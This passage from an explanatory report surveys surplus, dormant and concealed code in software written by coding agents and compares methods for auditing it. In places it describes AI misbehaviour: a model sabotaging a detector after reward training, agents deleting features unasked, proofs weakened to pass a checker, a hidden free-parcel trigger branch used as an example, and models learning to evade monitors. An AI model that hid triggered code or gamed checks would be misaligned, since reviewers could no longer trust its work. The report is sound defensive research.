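That is some evidence against spontaneous planting, but monitoring could miss a function that had not yet acted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly notes that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

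The sabotage in Anthropic's 2025 experiment is the closest documented case to code that behaves differently under test. After training that rewarded it for passing tests, the model wrote harmful code that nobody had requested. But the code weakened a detector directly and did not need a trigger.

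## What studies of agent-written repositories show

In real projects, people review agents' code and may tidy it later, so laboratory results do not show how much surplus code remains. Several large studies of agents' commits (saved sets of changes) and pull requests have found some unused code and a good deal of repetition. But their figures come from static analysis or what reviewers removed, and none counted inert code by deleting pieces and rerunning the tests.

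### Unused code in 300,000 commits

The largest count comes from *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026). It covers 302,579 commits in 6,299 GitHub repositories. Each commit's metadata names Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin as an author. The researchers ran static analysers on the changed files before and after each commit. They attributed a new problem to the commit only if it was on a line the commit had changed.

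They found 484,366 problems, of which 89.3% were code smells. Three of the most frequent rules concern unused code.

| Rule | Language | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Unused variables or parameters | JavaScript and TypeScript | 28,272 |
| Unused arguments | Python | 24,357 |
| Unused imports | Python | 17,376 |

Together these come to 70,005 cases, about 14% of all problems and 23 for every 100 commits. They all come from the 9% of commits that introduced any problem. The full number is probably higher, because the paper lists only the most frequent rules. Unreachable code is not among them, so the paper gives no count for it.

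Some of these cases are not inert. A function may have to accept an argument it ignores because its callers supply one, and importing a Python module runs the code inside it even if the program never uses the module. The analysers also make mistakes. Two of the researchers checked 99 reported problems by hand and found that about 86% were real.

Agents' commits also fixed 439,817 code smells, slightly more than the 432,748 they introduced. The counting rules favour fixes, because an old smell counted as fixed wherever it disappeared, while a new one counted only if it was on a changed line. But the researchers left out commits that only deleted code, which probably remove more smells than they add.

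Of the problems that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7% were still present in the latest version of the repository. The share was 21.3% for problems less than three months old and 22.8% for those older than nine months, which suggests that most problems that disappear do so early. In Stirling-PDF, for example, a maintainer removed an unused variable the day after Claude added it. A problem can also disappear because someone rewrote the whole file. The study does not report survival separately for unused code, and it has no comparison group of human commits.

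### Error handling that does nothing

The most common code smell in the same study was broad exception handling, with 41,374 cases. In ArchiveBox, a tool for saving web pages, Claude Code wrote a block that runs only when a data file fails to load, and then silently ignores the error, whatever it is. Such handlers catch too many kinds of error, but many may still be needed in some form.

*Beyond Functional Correctness* (Kashif, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes some exception handlers that do nothing. The researchers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to create ten applications averaging about 17,000 lines each. They ran the analyser SonarQube on the code and removed 1,612 false alarms by hand. Of the 3,193 issues that remained, 333 (10.4%) involved exception handling. In a social media app, several functions caught network errors and simply threw them again. These handlers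 are inert, because deleting them would not change what the program does.

Another 397 issues (12.4%), or about 2.3 per thousand lines, were classed as "dead, duplicate or redundant code". The category combines unused imports with repeated error messages and style rules, so only part of it is inert. Some inert code also falls outside it. In the same social media app, a variable had a starting value that every later branch replaced, and Kashif and colleagues counted this under variable use.

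### Unused code in human projects

People leave unused code behind as well. Xue and colleagues counted about one case of dead code per thousand functions in human-written Python, but unused code in larger systems often consists of whole methods and classes. *JavaScript Dead Code Identification, Elimination, and Empirical Assessment* describes an industrial web application in which 48% of developers' changes to dead methods were unnecessary, for example because someone later removed the method. *Detecting Missing Method Calls as Violations of the Majority Rule* (2013) reports a class in the Eclipse programming environment that was used only by a second class, which nothing used and nobody had edited for four years.

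These figures can't be compared directly with the rate in agents' commits, because the studies counted different things. When researchers run the same analyser on human-written and AI-written code, the human-written code sometimes has more defects. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), the analyser Pylint found more defects in human-written Python than in code from ChatGPT or DeepSeek-Coder, but fewer than in code from Qwen2.5-Coder.

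### Agents that extend their own programs

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) requires agents to build on their own earlier decisions, unlike most benchmarks, which give an agent one complete task. Its 36 problems are split into a total of 196 stages, called checkpoints. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files for text. Later checkpoints add two other languages, searches based on program structure, automatic corrections and then three more languages. At each checkpoint the agent sees the new requirements and its own earlier code, but never the earlier conversation or the tests.

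The benchmark has two measures of quality. The first is the share of lines that are wasteful or repeated:

verbosity = (lines flagged as wasteful or belonging to a repeated block) / (all lines).

A set of 137 search patterns flags wasteful lines, such as variables used only once or needless checks for an empty list. Verbosity is the share of a program's lines that are flagged or repeated, counting lines that are both only once. A 200-line program with 40 flagged lines and 50 repeated lines, including 10 that are both, has a verbosity of 80/200 = 0.40.

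The second measure, structural erosion, shows how far a program's complexity has collected in a few complicated functions. Each function *f* has a mass of

mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) · √SLOC(*f*),

where SLOC(*f*) is its number of lines of code and CC(*f*) is its cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through it. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with 100 lines and a complexity of 20, and ten functions with 25 lines and a complexity of 2. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have 10 each, so erosion is 200/300, or about 0.67.

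Neither measure counts inert code. Repeated blocks usually run, and deleting one without redirecting its callers would break the program. The parcel function from the first section has five pieces of surplus, but its erosion is zero because it has few branches.

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models with a plain instruction to solve the problem. None solved any problem from start to finish, and the best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded the program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. It wrote a separate pair of branches for each of seven command-line options, where one shared helper function would have been enough.

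Almost all of the growth in verbosity came from repetition. Duplication rose by 96%, while the density of flagged patterns rose by only 0.3%. The flagged patterns are closer to inert code than duplication is. Their stable density suggests that models produce them at a similar rate in all the code they write, and gives little sign that they build up faster as a program evolves, the way introns do.

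For comparison, the researchers measured 473 human-written Python repositories, sampling up to 30 commits from the history of each.

| Measure | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Change in verbosity per step | +0.0144 | +0.0022 |
| Change in erosion per step | +0.0264 | +0.0053 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose and 2.0 times as eroded as the human code. Differences in review probably do not explain the whole gap, because human hobby projects with fewer than 100 stars on GitHub had an average verbosity of 0.21, hardly higher than that of major projects. But the comparison is biased against the agents in one respect, because the search patterns were based partly on wasteful code that agents had written. The rates of change are also hard to compare, because a step is a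 substantial new set of requirements for an agent but only the interval between two sampled commits for a human project.

Orlanski and colleagues then gave three models an "anti-slop" instruction that listed wasteful and over-engineered patterns to avoid. The table shows averages without and with the instruction.

| Model | Verbosity | Erosion | Checkpoints passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.46 → 0.31 | 0.64 → 0.42 | 11.2% → 11.2% |
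| GPT-5.4 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 10.7% → 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% |

With the instruction, GPT-5.5's code was nearly as concise as the human repositories and less eroded. A good part of the gap therefore reflects what people ask for rather than what the model can write. But the instruction mostly lowered the starting levels of verbosity and erosion, and quality still declined from checkpoint to checkpoint, except with GPT-5.4. The apparent loss of correctness may be partly luck, because the figures without the instruction come from each model's best ordinary run.

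### Complexity and repetition in other projects

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that did not. It used difference-in-differences, which measures the change among adopters relative to the change in the comparison group. For example, if complexity rose by 56% among adopters and by 10% in the other projects over the same months, the estimated effect would be an increase of about 42% (1.56/1.10).

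The researchers found that effect for complexity. Static-analysis warnings rose by 30%. Adopters also added far more code in the first month, but that gain disappeared after two months, while the increases in warnings and complexity remained. The share of duplicated lines rose by 7%, which could be due to chance. This result fits poorly with the growth of duplication in SlopCodeBench, though SonarQube usually counts only long repeated blocks and would miss shorter ones. Projects in the comparison group may have used other AI tools, so the study estimates the effect of adding Cursor to whatever developers already used.

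Two other studies reached opposite results on repetition. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared each new function in a pull request with the project's existing functions, using a model that represents the meaning of code as numbers. On average, the closest match in agents' pull requests was 1.87 times as similar as in human ones. The result comes from a single repository, and a pull request with many new functions has more chances to include a close match. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found more duplicated lines in human-written files, mainly because people repeated code across files.

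Both findings could be right. Huang and colleagues suggest that people tend to copy and paste code, whereas models tend to rewrite the same logic in different words. A tool that looks for matching text would then find the human copies but miss many of the agents' rewritten ones.

*AI-Generated Smells* (Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby, 2026) examined 20 programs built by MetaGPT, a system in which several agents take roles such as architect and engineer. The number of architectural smells, such as badly arranged dependencies between modules, was strongly correlated with the number of lines (a rank correlation of 0.94). The paper presents this as a law of declining quality, but it counts smells per program, so a program twice as long would have about twice as many even if the number per line stayed the same.

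The paper also reports that more detailed requirements made no difference. But the more detailed prompts also included extra features, so this is a weak test of detail alone. In a separate experiment on 90 programming problems, general coding standards and a template did not reduce the number of overlong functions. The anti-slop instruction may have worked better because it named the patterns to avoid.

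### How much agents add and delete

Agents' pull requests differ from human ones more in how many lines they delete than in how many they add. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared 24,014 merged pull requests by agents with 5,081 by people. If we pick one of each at random and count ties as half, the human one adds more lines about 64% of the time and deletes more lines about 72% of the time. Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in Python projects. Agents and people added about the same number of lines on average (23.8 and 23.0), but agents deleted fewer (16.6 and 25.5), though the difference in deletions was not statistically significant.

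Maintainers seem to prefer changes that remove more code. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,262 attempts by agents to make software faster. Deletions made up 26% of the changed lines in accepted attempts and 15% in rejected ones, and the difference held within the same agent and the same repository. This difference does not show that deleting code causes acceptance. Agents most often sped programs up by caching (storing results for reuse), which usually adds code.

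Reviewers also remove some of the code that agents add. Watanabe, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *What to Cut?*, followed 12,343 agent-written methods in 1,664 merged Python pull requests. Reviewers or pull request authors deleted 2.6% of the methods before the merge. Three-quarters of the pull requests had no revisions, and in the rest, 9.9% of the methods were deleted. The deleted methods tended to be longer and to have longer names than those that were kept.

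These percentages do not measure surplus code, because a team may delete a useful method when its plans change or merge a useless one that nobody noticed. Surplus methods can also look good in isolation. When Watanabe and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether one method would survive, it predicted survival because the code was readable and followed good practice. The method did not survive, and its code alone could not have shown whether the rest of the project needed it.

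### Dormant differences and misleading descriptions

Qi and colleagues also ran 30 merged performance fixes that included changes to tests. Fourteen changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the tests did not cover, although a performance fix should normally change only the speed. This is direct evidence that behaviour changes that tests miss also pass review, but the sample is small and some of the changes may be harmless.

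There is less evidence on concealed code. According to *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026), 1.7% of agents' pull requests have descriptions that are highly inconsistent with the code. Some understate the scope of the change, which fits the definition of concealed code. Others describe changes the agent never made, so the share with concealed code is smaller than 1.7% on this measure. However, a check of the whole description could easily miss one undisclosed branch. Ogenrwot and Businge found that, on average, agents' descriptions matched their changes slightly better than people's did.

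### Why agents might delete too little

Agents might leave old code in place because deleting it is risky. Suppose an agent's change has an 80% chance of passing the tests, and the agent is 95% sure that nothing uses an old function. Deleting the function lowers the chance of passing to 76%, while leaving it keeps the chance at 80%. Removal bias in genetic programming is a similar asymmetry, but an agent can anticipate the damage before it makes a change.

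This explanation does not require surplus code to have any benefit of its own, but training could still contribute. If attempts that delete old code fail slightly more often, the covariance rule predicts that rewards for passing tests will make deletion rarer. Caution about deleting code could also come from human code in the training data, or from sensible reasoning about an unfamiliar project.

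Agents are not always cautious, and sometimes edit code that needs no changes. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), researchers asked agents to review and fix five pull requests that were already correct. Claude Sonnet 5.5 edited the code in all 25 runs. Claude Fable 5.1 made unnecessary edits in 20 runs and deleted the new feature in the other five. When the agents could consult an external checker that reported nothing to fix, they left the code alone every time. A request to fix code may lead an agent to change it, just as a request for a feature leads it to add code.

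The tasks may therefore explain part of the imbalance. People may give agents new features to build and clear out old code themselves, and Ogenrwot and Businge did not match pull requests by task. SlopCodeBench holds the tasks constant, but nearly every checkpoint adds requirements and keeps the old ones, so the agent has few obvious reasons to delete anything. In evolutionary search, models were free to remove lines, but many of the lines they removed later came back.

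None of the repository studies compares a model before and after reinforcement learning. An increase in code smells could come from the model's habits, the instructions built into the tool, the user's request or the reviewer's standards. An experiment could test whether agents leave unused code in place out of caution or habit by planting unused functions in a project and giving half of the agents proof that nothing calls them. If caution is the reason, those agents should delete many more of the functions than the others. Running the same test on a model before and after training would show whether the reward had made it less likely to delete unused code.

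## What this means for auditing agent-written code

An agent that leaves an old function in place avoids breaking anything today, but the function can still do damage years later. The best-known case predates coding agents. On August 1, 2012, the American broker Knight Capital ran an update that reactivated a trading function it had stopped using in 2003, which nobody had tried to hide. The firm lost more than $460 million.

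### The unused function at Knight Capital

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes what went wrong. Knight's order router split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent these to the stock exchanges. The unused function, Power Peg, was part of the router. It originally counted the shares traded and stopped once the parent order was complete. In 2005, two years after retiring Power Peg, Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the router's code and did not retest the function. Power Peg would no longer stop when the parent order was complete, but this didn't matter as long as nothing called it.

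In 2012, Knight wrote code for a new retail trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked. When the programme opened, seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth the flag activated Power Peg, which turned 212 parent orders into millions of child orders. Knight made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, losing roughly $10 million a minute. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle charges that it had broken the rule on safeguards for market access.

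Power Peg was dormant code, and changes elsewhere made it dangerous. A reviewer who read the function when it was new would have found a working counter. A test that called it after 2005 would have exposed the fault, but teams rarely test functions they no longer use. The SEC also faulted Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a control would have caught the problem even if no one knew Power Peg still existed.

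The case shows how much dormant code can cost, but it can't tell us how often dormant code causes harm. An agent could create the same conditions by writing new code beside old code and reusing names or settings.

### What each method would find in the parcel function

The parcel function from the opening section has five pieces of surplus code: an unused variable, an unreachable branch for parcels above 50 kilograms, a guard against a missing rate, a decoy called `validate_input`, and a concealed branch that makes a parcel free if the delivery note is `ref-7731`. The table shows which pieces each audit method would flag, given the shop's two tests.

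| Method | Unused variable | 50-kg branch | Missing-rate guard | Decoy | Free-parcel branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability and usage analysis | Yes | If the tool compares conditions | No | Yes | No |
| Test coverage | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Removal tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mutation testing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Comparison with an independent version | No | No | If an input lacks the rate | No | If an input has the exact reference |
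| Symbolic execution | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proof of the full pricing rule | No | No | If the rule covers missing rates | No | Yes |

Removal tests and mutation testing flag every piece, including the useful guard. A proof that the code follows the pricing rule is unaffected by three harmless pieces and fails on the one that ships parcels for free, but someone has to write down the rule first.

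### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis starts at a program's entry points, follows every call and branch, and reports code that no path reaches. Usage analysis reports values that the program never reads. Neither needs tests. But according to *DCE-LLM*, the dead-code finder Vulture recognises unreachable code only after a `return` statement or under simple conditions that it can evaluate directly. Vulture would report the unused variable and the decoy but miss the 50-kilogram branch.

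*DCE-LLM* describes a tool that uses language models to find dead code. A small model estimates the probability that a program contains dead code. The tool then removes one line at a time, or masks it if it is a condition, and repeats the estimate. If the probability falls, the tool flags that line. A larger model examines the flagged lines, explains its conclusion and writes a cleaned version of the program.

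The usual measure of such a tool is its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of cases found). The tool scored 94.0% on unused code and 96.7% on unreachable code, while GPT-4o scored 41.0% and 64.0%. IntelliJ IDEA, a widely used programming environment, recognised only 18 of the 62 patterns of unreachable code the researchers collected. One such pattern sorts a list and then checks whether its first element is larger than its last.

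These scores are less impressive than they look. The researchers labeled the unused code with Vulture and IntelliJ IDEA, so the 94.0% score measures agreement with existing tools, not the ability to find unused code that they miss. The researchers also inserted the unreachable branches themselves, although they reserved 30 of the patterns for testing. The small model reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so it cannot check whether another file in a large project calls a function.

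The share of the tool's alarms that are correct also depends on how common dead code is. About a third of the test programs contained some, and the tool wrongly flagged 0.3% of the clean ones. In the human-written Python dataset described earlier, only about one function in a thousand had dead code. If the tool's error rates stayed the same there, it would raise about one correct alarm and three false ones per 1,000 functions.

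No tool can determine for every program whether a piece of code is inert. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide, for all programs, any non-trivial property of what a program computes. Suppose the parcel function ran an arbitrary calculation and returned 0 euros if it finished. To determine whether the line that returns 0 is inert, a tool would have to determine whether the calculation finishes, which Alan Turing had already shown no algorithm can do in general. A tool can still give an answer for many programs. For example, it can easily work out that every parcel above 50 kilograms is also above 20. But on some programs it must give up, run forever or risk a wrong answer.

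### Coverage, removal and mutation

Coverage tools are cheap, and they draw attention to the free-parcel branch because that branch has a line of its own. The same behaviour does not need one:

```python
return (5 + rate * kg) * (note != "ref-7731")
```

Python treats a true comparison as 1 and a false one as 0, so this line charges the normal price unless the note contains the secret reference. The 2-kilogram test executes the whole line, so a coverage tool reports nothing unusual.

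A removal test would still flag it, because the tests pass after someone deletes the multiplication. But there can be too many possible deletions to try them all. A program with 20 removable parts has 190 pairs of parts and more than a million combinations. Automated tools therefore usually try to delete large blocks first and divide a block only if a test fails. This finds a smaller program that passes the tests, but not necessarily the smallest. Removal tests also have every weakness of the test suite they rely on, so they miss special-casing.

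Mutation testing changes code instead of deleting it. A tool replaces `>` with `>=`, or one number with another, and reruns the tests. A changed version that still passes is called a surviving mutant. In the parcel function, raising the 15-euro charge to 16 makes the 30-kilogram test fail, but moving the threshold from 20 to 25 kilograms produces a surviving mutant, because the shop tests only parcels of 2 and 30 kilograms. Removal tests miss this gap because deleting the whole threshold check makes a test fail.

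Auditors can use the surviving mutants to improve the tests. At a rate of 3 euros, a 22-kilogram parcel should cost 81 euros, and a test that checks this price eliminates the mutant with the wrong threshold. A test with an empty rate table does the same for changes to the fallback rate. Once the tests cover everything in the specification, the remaining survivors are in inert code or in code whose behaviour nobody specified. Changing the string `ref-7731` would still produce a survivor, which would lead the auditor to the concealed branch.

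If a project has 2,000 mutants and its tests take 30 seconds, a full run of mutation testing takes about 17 hours on one machine. Someone also has to examine the mutants that pass the tests, and Rice's theorem rules out a general method for deciding which of them behave exactly like the original program.

### Comparison with an independent implementation

An auditor who has two programs for the same task can run both on many inputs and investigate every disagreement, without needing a list of correct answers. *Keel* (2026) used this method to compare two programs that check safety proofs for code about to run inside the Linux kernel. The researchers gave both checkers about 64 million altered proof certificates and read the suspicious disagreements by hand. The comparison exposed five bugs in the older checker, including two that the researchers found no other way. The new checker, which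 has a mathematical proof of its own, never crashed.

The method cannot find inert code, because inert code never causes a disagreement. It finds dormant code only if some input triggers it, and random inputs rarely trigger a deliberate condition. Suppose a branch acts only when a 32-bit number has one exact value. The chance that *N* random inputs hit that value is

1 − (1 − 2⁻³²)ᴺ ≈ *N* / 2³².

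If hidden code runs only when an input equals one specific 32-bit value, ten million random tests have about a 0.23% chance of triggering it. A 50% chance would take almost three billion tests. At a million tests per second, a computer could try every 32-bit value in about 72 minutes, but trying every 64-bit value would take more than 580,000 years.

Ten million random eight-character strings of lower-case letters, digits and hyphens have about one chance in 350,000 of including the free-parcel reference. A tester who knows that references consist of `ref-` and four digits needs at most 10,000 attempts. An easier method, which many automatic testing tools use, is to try every string that appears in the program as an input. This finds `ref-7731` at once, but it fails if the program stores only a hash of the reference, a scrambled value from which nobody can practically recover the original.

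The second implementation also has to be independent. If two agents based on the same model write the two versions, they may misread the specification in the same way. A translation of the code is even less useful as a check. In *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), agents copied functions from the standard Python interpreter line by line into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and tested each copy against the original on tens of thousands of inputs. These tests check whether the copy matches the original, so a faithful copy of the parcel function would pass them and still give away the same parcels.

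### Symbolic execution

Symbolic execution leaves the inputs as unknowns and records the conditions along each path, rather than trying values one by one. A solver then looks for inputs that satisfy those conditions. To reach the 50-kilogram branch, a parcel would have to weigh more than 50 kilograms and no more than 20, so the solver proves that the branch is unreachable. For the free-parcel branch, the solver finds an input such as a 1-kilogram parcel with the note `ref-7731`. The method's great advantage over random testing is that a rare trigger is no harder to find than a common one if the condition is simple.

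Exploring paths does not reveal the unused variable, because it lies on every path. The number of paths is a larger problem. Each independent yes-or-no condition can double it, so 30 conditions can produce more than a billion paths, and a loop may add indefinitely many. The solver also cannot find the input that matches a hashed trigger. Even when it finds the input that makes a parcel free, the result does not show whether the shop intended a promotion.

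### What formal proofs cover

A formal proof covers every input within its assumptions, and a small program called a proof checker verifies each step. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that AI will make such proofs cheap enough for ordinary software, and would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. It would not matter if the model made things up, because the checker rejects invalid proofs.

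The largest demonstration so far is Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Anthropic and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. These libraries are established projects rather than agent-written programs, so the work tests the audit method but doesn't measure the quality of agents' code.

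The properties to prove came from the libraries' existing fuzz harnesses, not from Claude. These are small programs that feed generated data into a library to see whether it fails, and the researchers turned them into formal statements. In *Pre-QED* (2026), the resulting property is that for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program ends normally, without a memory error or a failed assertion, whatever the modelled operating system does. The proofs are about the compiled programs and are typically about 600,000 lines each.

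According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points, not every function in the libraries. They assume a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory on a modelled RISC-V processor, and they do not rule out other kinds of bug. Some harnesses check for more than crashes, such as whether decompressing a compressed file restores the original, and proofs for those harnesses cover the additional checks too. However, *Pre-QED* questions whether harnesses written for testing make good specifications.

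Whether a proof exposes surplus code depends on the property being proved. Suppose someone proves that the parcel function never crashes for any positive weight and any table of rates. That proof relies on the guard against a missing rate, which the tests don't check, so the proof fails if someone deletes the guard. But it doesn't expose the free-parcel branch, because that branch doesn't crash either.

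An attempt to prove the pricing rule for every weight, rate and note would fail at the free-parcel branch, so nobody would need to guess the reference. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report on the same project, describes a proof of this stronger kind, which shows that the compression code in the Linux kernel follows its published standard. Even a complete proof leaves inert code in place, but it does establish that the code cannot affect the results.

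Proofs also rest on software that nobody has proved correct. *log who watches the watchers*, on kirancodes.me, describes a Claude agent's attack on a Lean compression library that comes with a proof that decompression exactly reverses compression for data under one gigabyte. In more than 105 million runs, the agent found no memory flaw in the proved code, but it found one in the Lean runtime. The theorem also does not rule out hidden code, since it would still hold if the compressor secretly added a marker to certain files and the decompressor removed it.

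In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) accept that AI-written proofs find real bugs but object that the checker cannot tell whether the statement being proved is the right one. They work for a company that sells verification, but their examples come from published research. In one benchmark, leading language models wrote formal models of real systems with almost perfect syntax, but only about 46% of the formal models' behaviour matched the actual code. In another case, a language model had to formalise the false step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" and declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the premise is impossible and the false step becomes provable.

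Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove. For instance, it could prove that the parcel function charges correctly whenever a parcel weighs both less than 10 kilograms and more than 20. No parcel can meet both conditions, so the theorem would satisfy the checker without establishing anything about the function, which makes it the counterpart of a decoy kernel. People therefore still have to review the specification, though it is often much shorter than the program.

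### Review when nobody has written a specification

Most projects have no formal specification, and concealed code rarely crashes. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) addresses the similar problem of finding bugs that break a program's unwritten rules without triggering the failures that automatic tools detect. The researchers tested four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest worked best.

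In *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*, Faisal (2026) identifies the two most successful methods for finding bugs. In one, an agent reads the source code and looks for flaws. In the other, it tries to argue informally that the program is correct, and each step that fails points to a possible bug. When Claude tried to show that Rust is memory-safe, it found dozens of counterexamples. One was a five-line program that reads memory it has already released, because of a flaw that had been in the compiler for more than seven years.

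In the parcel function, an informal argument that every parcel is charged at least 5 euros would fail at the free-parcel branch, regardless of the comment above that branch. Such arguments are therefore a promising way to find concealed code. But the bugs in the study were presumably mistakes, and code written to deceive the model reviewing it is harder to review.

### Why rare concealed code produces mostly false alarms

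Suppose a large company has 100,000 dormant fragments in its code, and ten of them are concealed. A detector that catches 90% of concealed fragments and wrongly flags 5% of the others will find nine of the ten, but it will also raise 0.05 × 99,990, or about 5,000, false alarms. Only about one alarm in 560 is correct. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, checking them all takes about 835 hours.

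For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.009%. Adding a second detector with the same accuracy would help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the first's. Counting only the programs that both detectors flag would then leave about eight true alarms and 250 false ones. Two detectors built on similar models would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

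People stop reading alarms that are usually unimportant. Before the market opened on August 1, 2012, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". According to the SEC, Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them.

The same detector is much more useful where the behaviour is common. Jiang and colleagues built a monitor that combines a model's internal states while it writes code with features of the finished files. Given two attempts at the same problem, one with a shortcut and one without, it scored the attempt with the shortcut higher 99.7% of the time. About 20% of the attempts in their test data contained shortcuts, because the prompts permitted them. At that rate, even the hypothetical detector above would raise 180 correct alarms and 40 false ones per 1,000 attempts. At the 0.9% rate found under the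 same study's neutral prompt, it would raise about eight correct alarms and 50 false ones.

### Removing surplus code before the main review

The number of false alarms grows with the amount of code an auditor has to examine, so removing harmless clutter first reduces the work in the rest of the audit. If the company in the example could delete 60,000 harmless fragments, the false alarms would fall from 5,000 to 2,000, and the ten concealed fragments would remain among fewer others.

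Clutter may also mislead the language models that increasingly review code. *DCE-LLM* cites experiments from 2023 in which adding dead code reduced models' accuracy at detecting vulnerabilities by up to 12.7%. Current models may be harder to confuse, but someone who wants to hide a function still has a reason to surround it with plausible filler.

Inert code is the safest to remove, provided the auditor has shown that it is inert and not merely unused in the tests. Auditors need to judge dormant code piece by piece, because a cleanup that relies on tests will delete the guard against a missing rate along with the free-parcel branch. In the training experiments with database queries, precautions readily disappeared when the tests didn't cover them. Before deleting a fragment, an auditor can look for an input that triggers it, by symbolic execution or by reading the condition, and ask whether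 anyone wants the result. If someone does, the auditor can add that input to the tests so that the next cleanup keeps the code.

Removal can also fail partway. Knight meant to delete Power Peg but missed one server, and the loss occurred when that server received the new flag. Knight could have avoided this by confirming that the old function was gone from every server before reusing the flag. If a team isn't sure whether anything still uses a function, it can first make the function log each call, or stop the program with an error where that is safe. Logs from the running system show what customers use, which test coverage doesn't measure. Neither method detects a use that hasn't been triggered yet.

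### Prevention in training and inspection afterwards

Developers can try to train models not to write surplus code. A change to training affects every program the model writes afterwards, whereas an inspection has to be repeated for each program. The experiments described earlier are encouraging, since recording kernel launches stopped uncalled decoys from earning rewards and penalties on edit size made repairs smaller.

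Jiang and colleagues also used their monitor's score as a penalty during reinforcement learning. The share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the model still produced honest, correct solutions. The monitor remained accurate as the model changed. This is encouraging because penalising what a detector flags can teach a model to evade the detector, as happened in other experiments. But the study used one small model and prompts that invited cheating, so it does not show how well the penalty would work against shortcuts that a model discovers by itself.

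A penalty on all code that a model could delete without failing a test, similar to parsimony pressure in genetic programming, would also discourage useful safeguards such as the missing-rate guard. Before using such a penalty, developers would need tests for the situations in which safeguards matter. Those tests would be worth writing even without the penalty, because they also make special-casing harder.

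Most organisations that use coding agents cannot change how the models were trained, so they must rely on instructions and inspection. They do have one advantage over the developer, because a model can adapt during training to any check that affects its reward but not to one that its training never included. Developers could keep the same advantage by leaving some audit methods out of the reward. For example, they could run removal tests on a sample of programs and use the results only to measure how much surplus code remains. If results on the training checks improve steadily while results on the separate audit do not, the model has probably learned to satisfy the checks.
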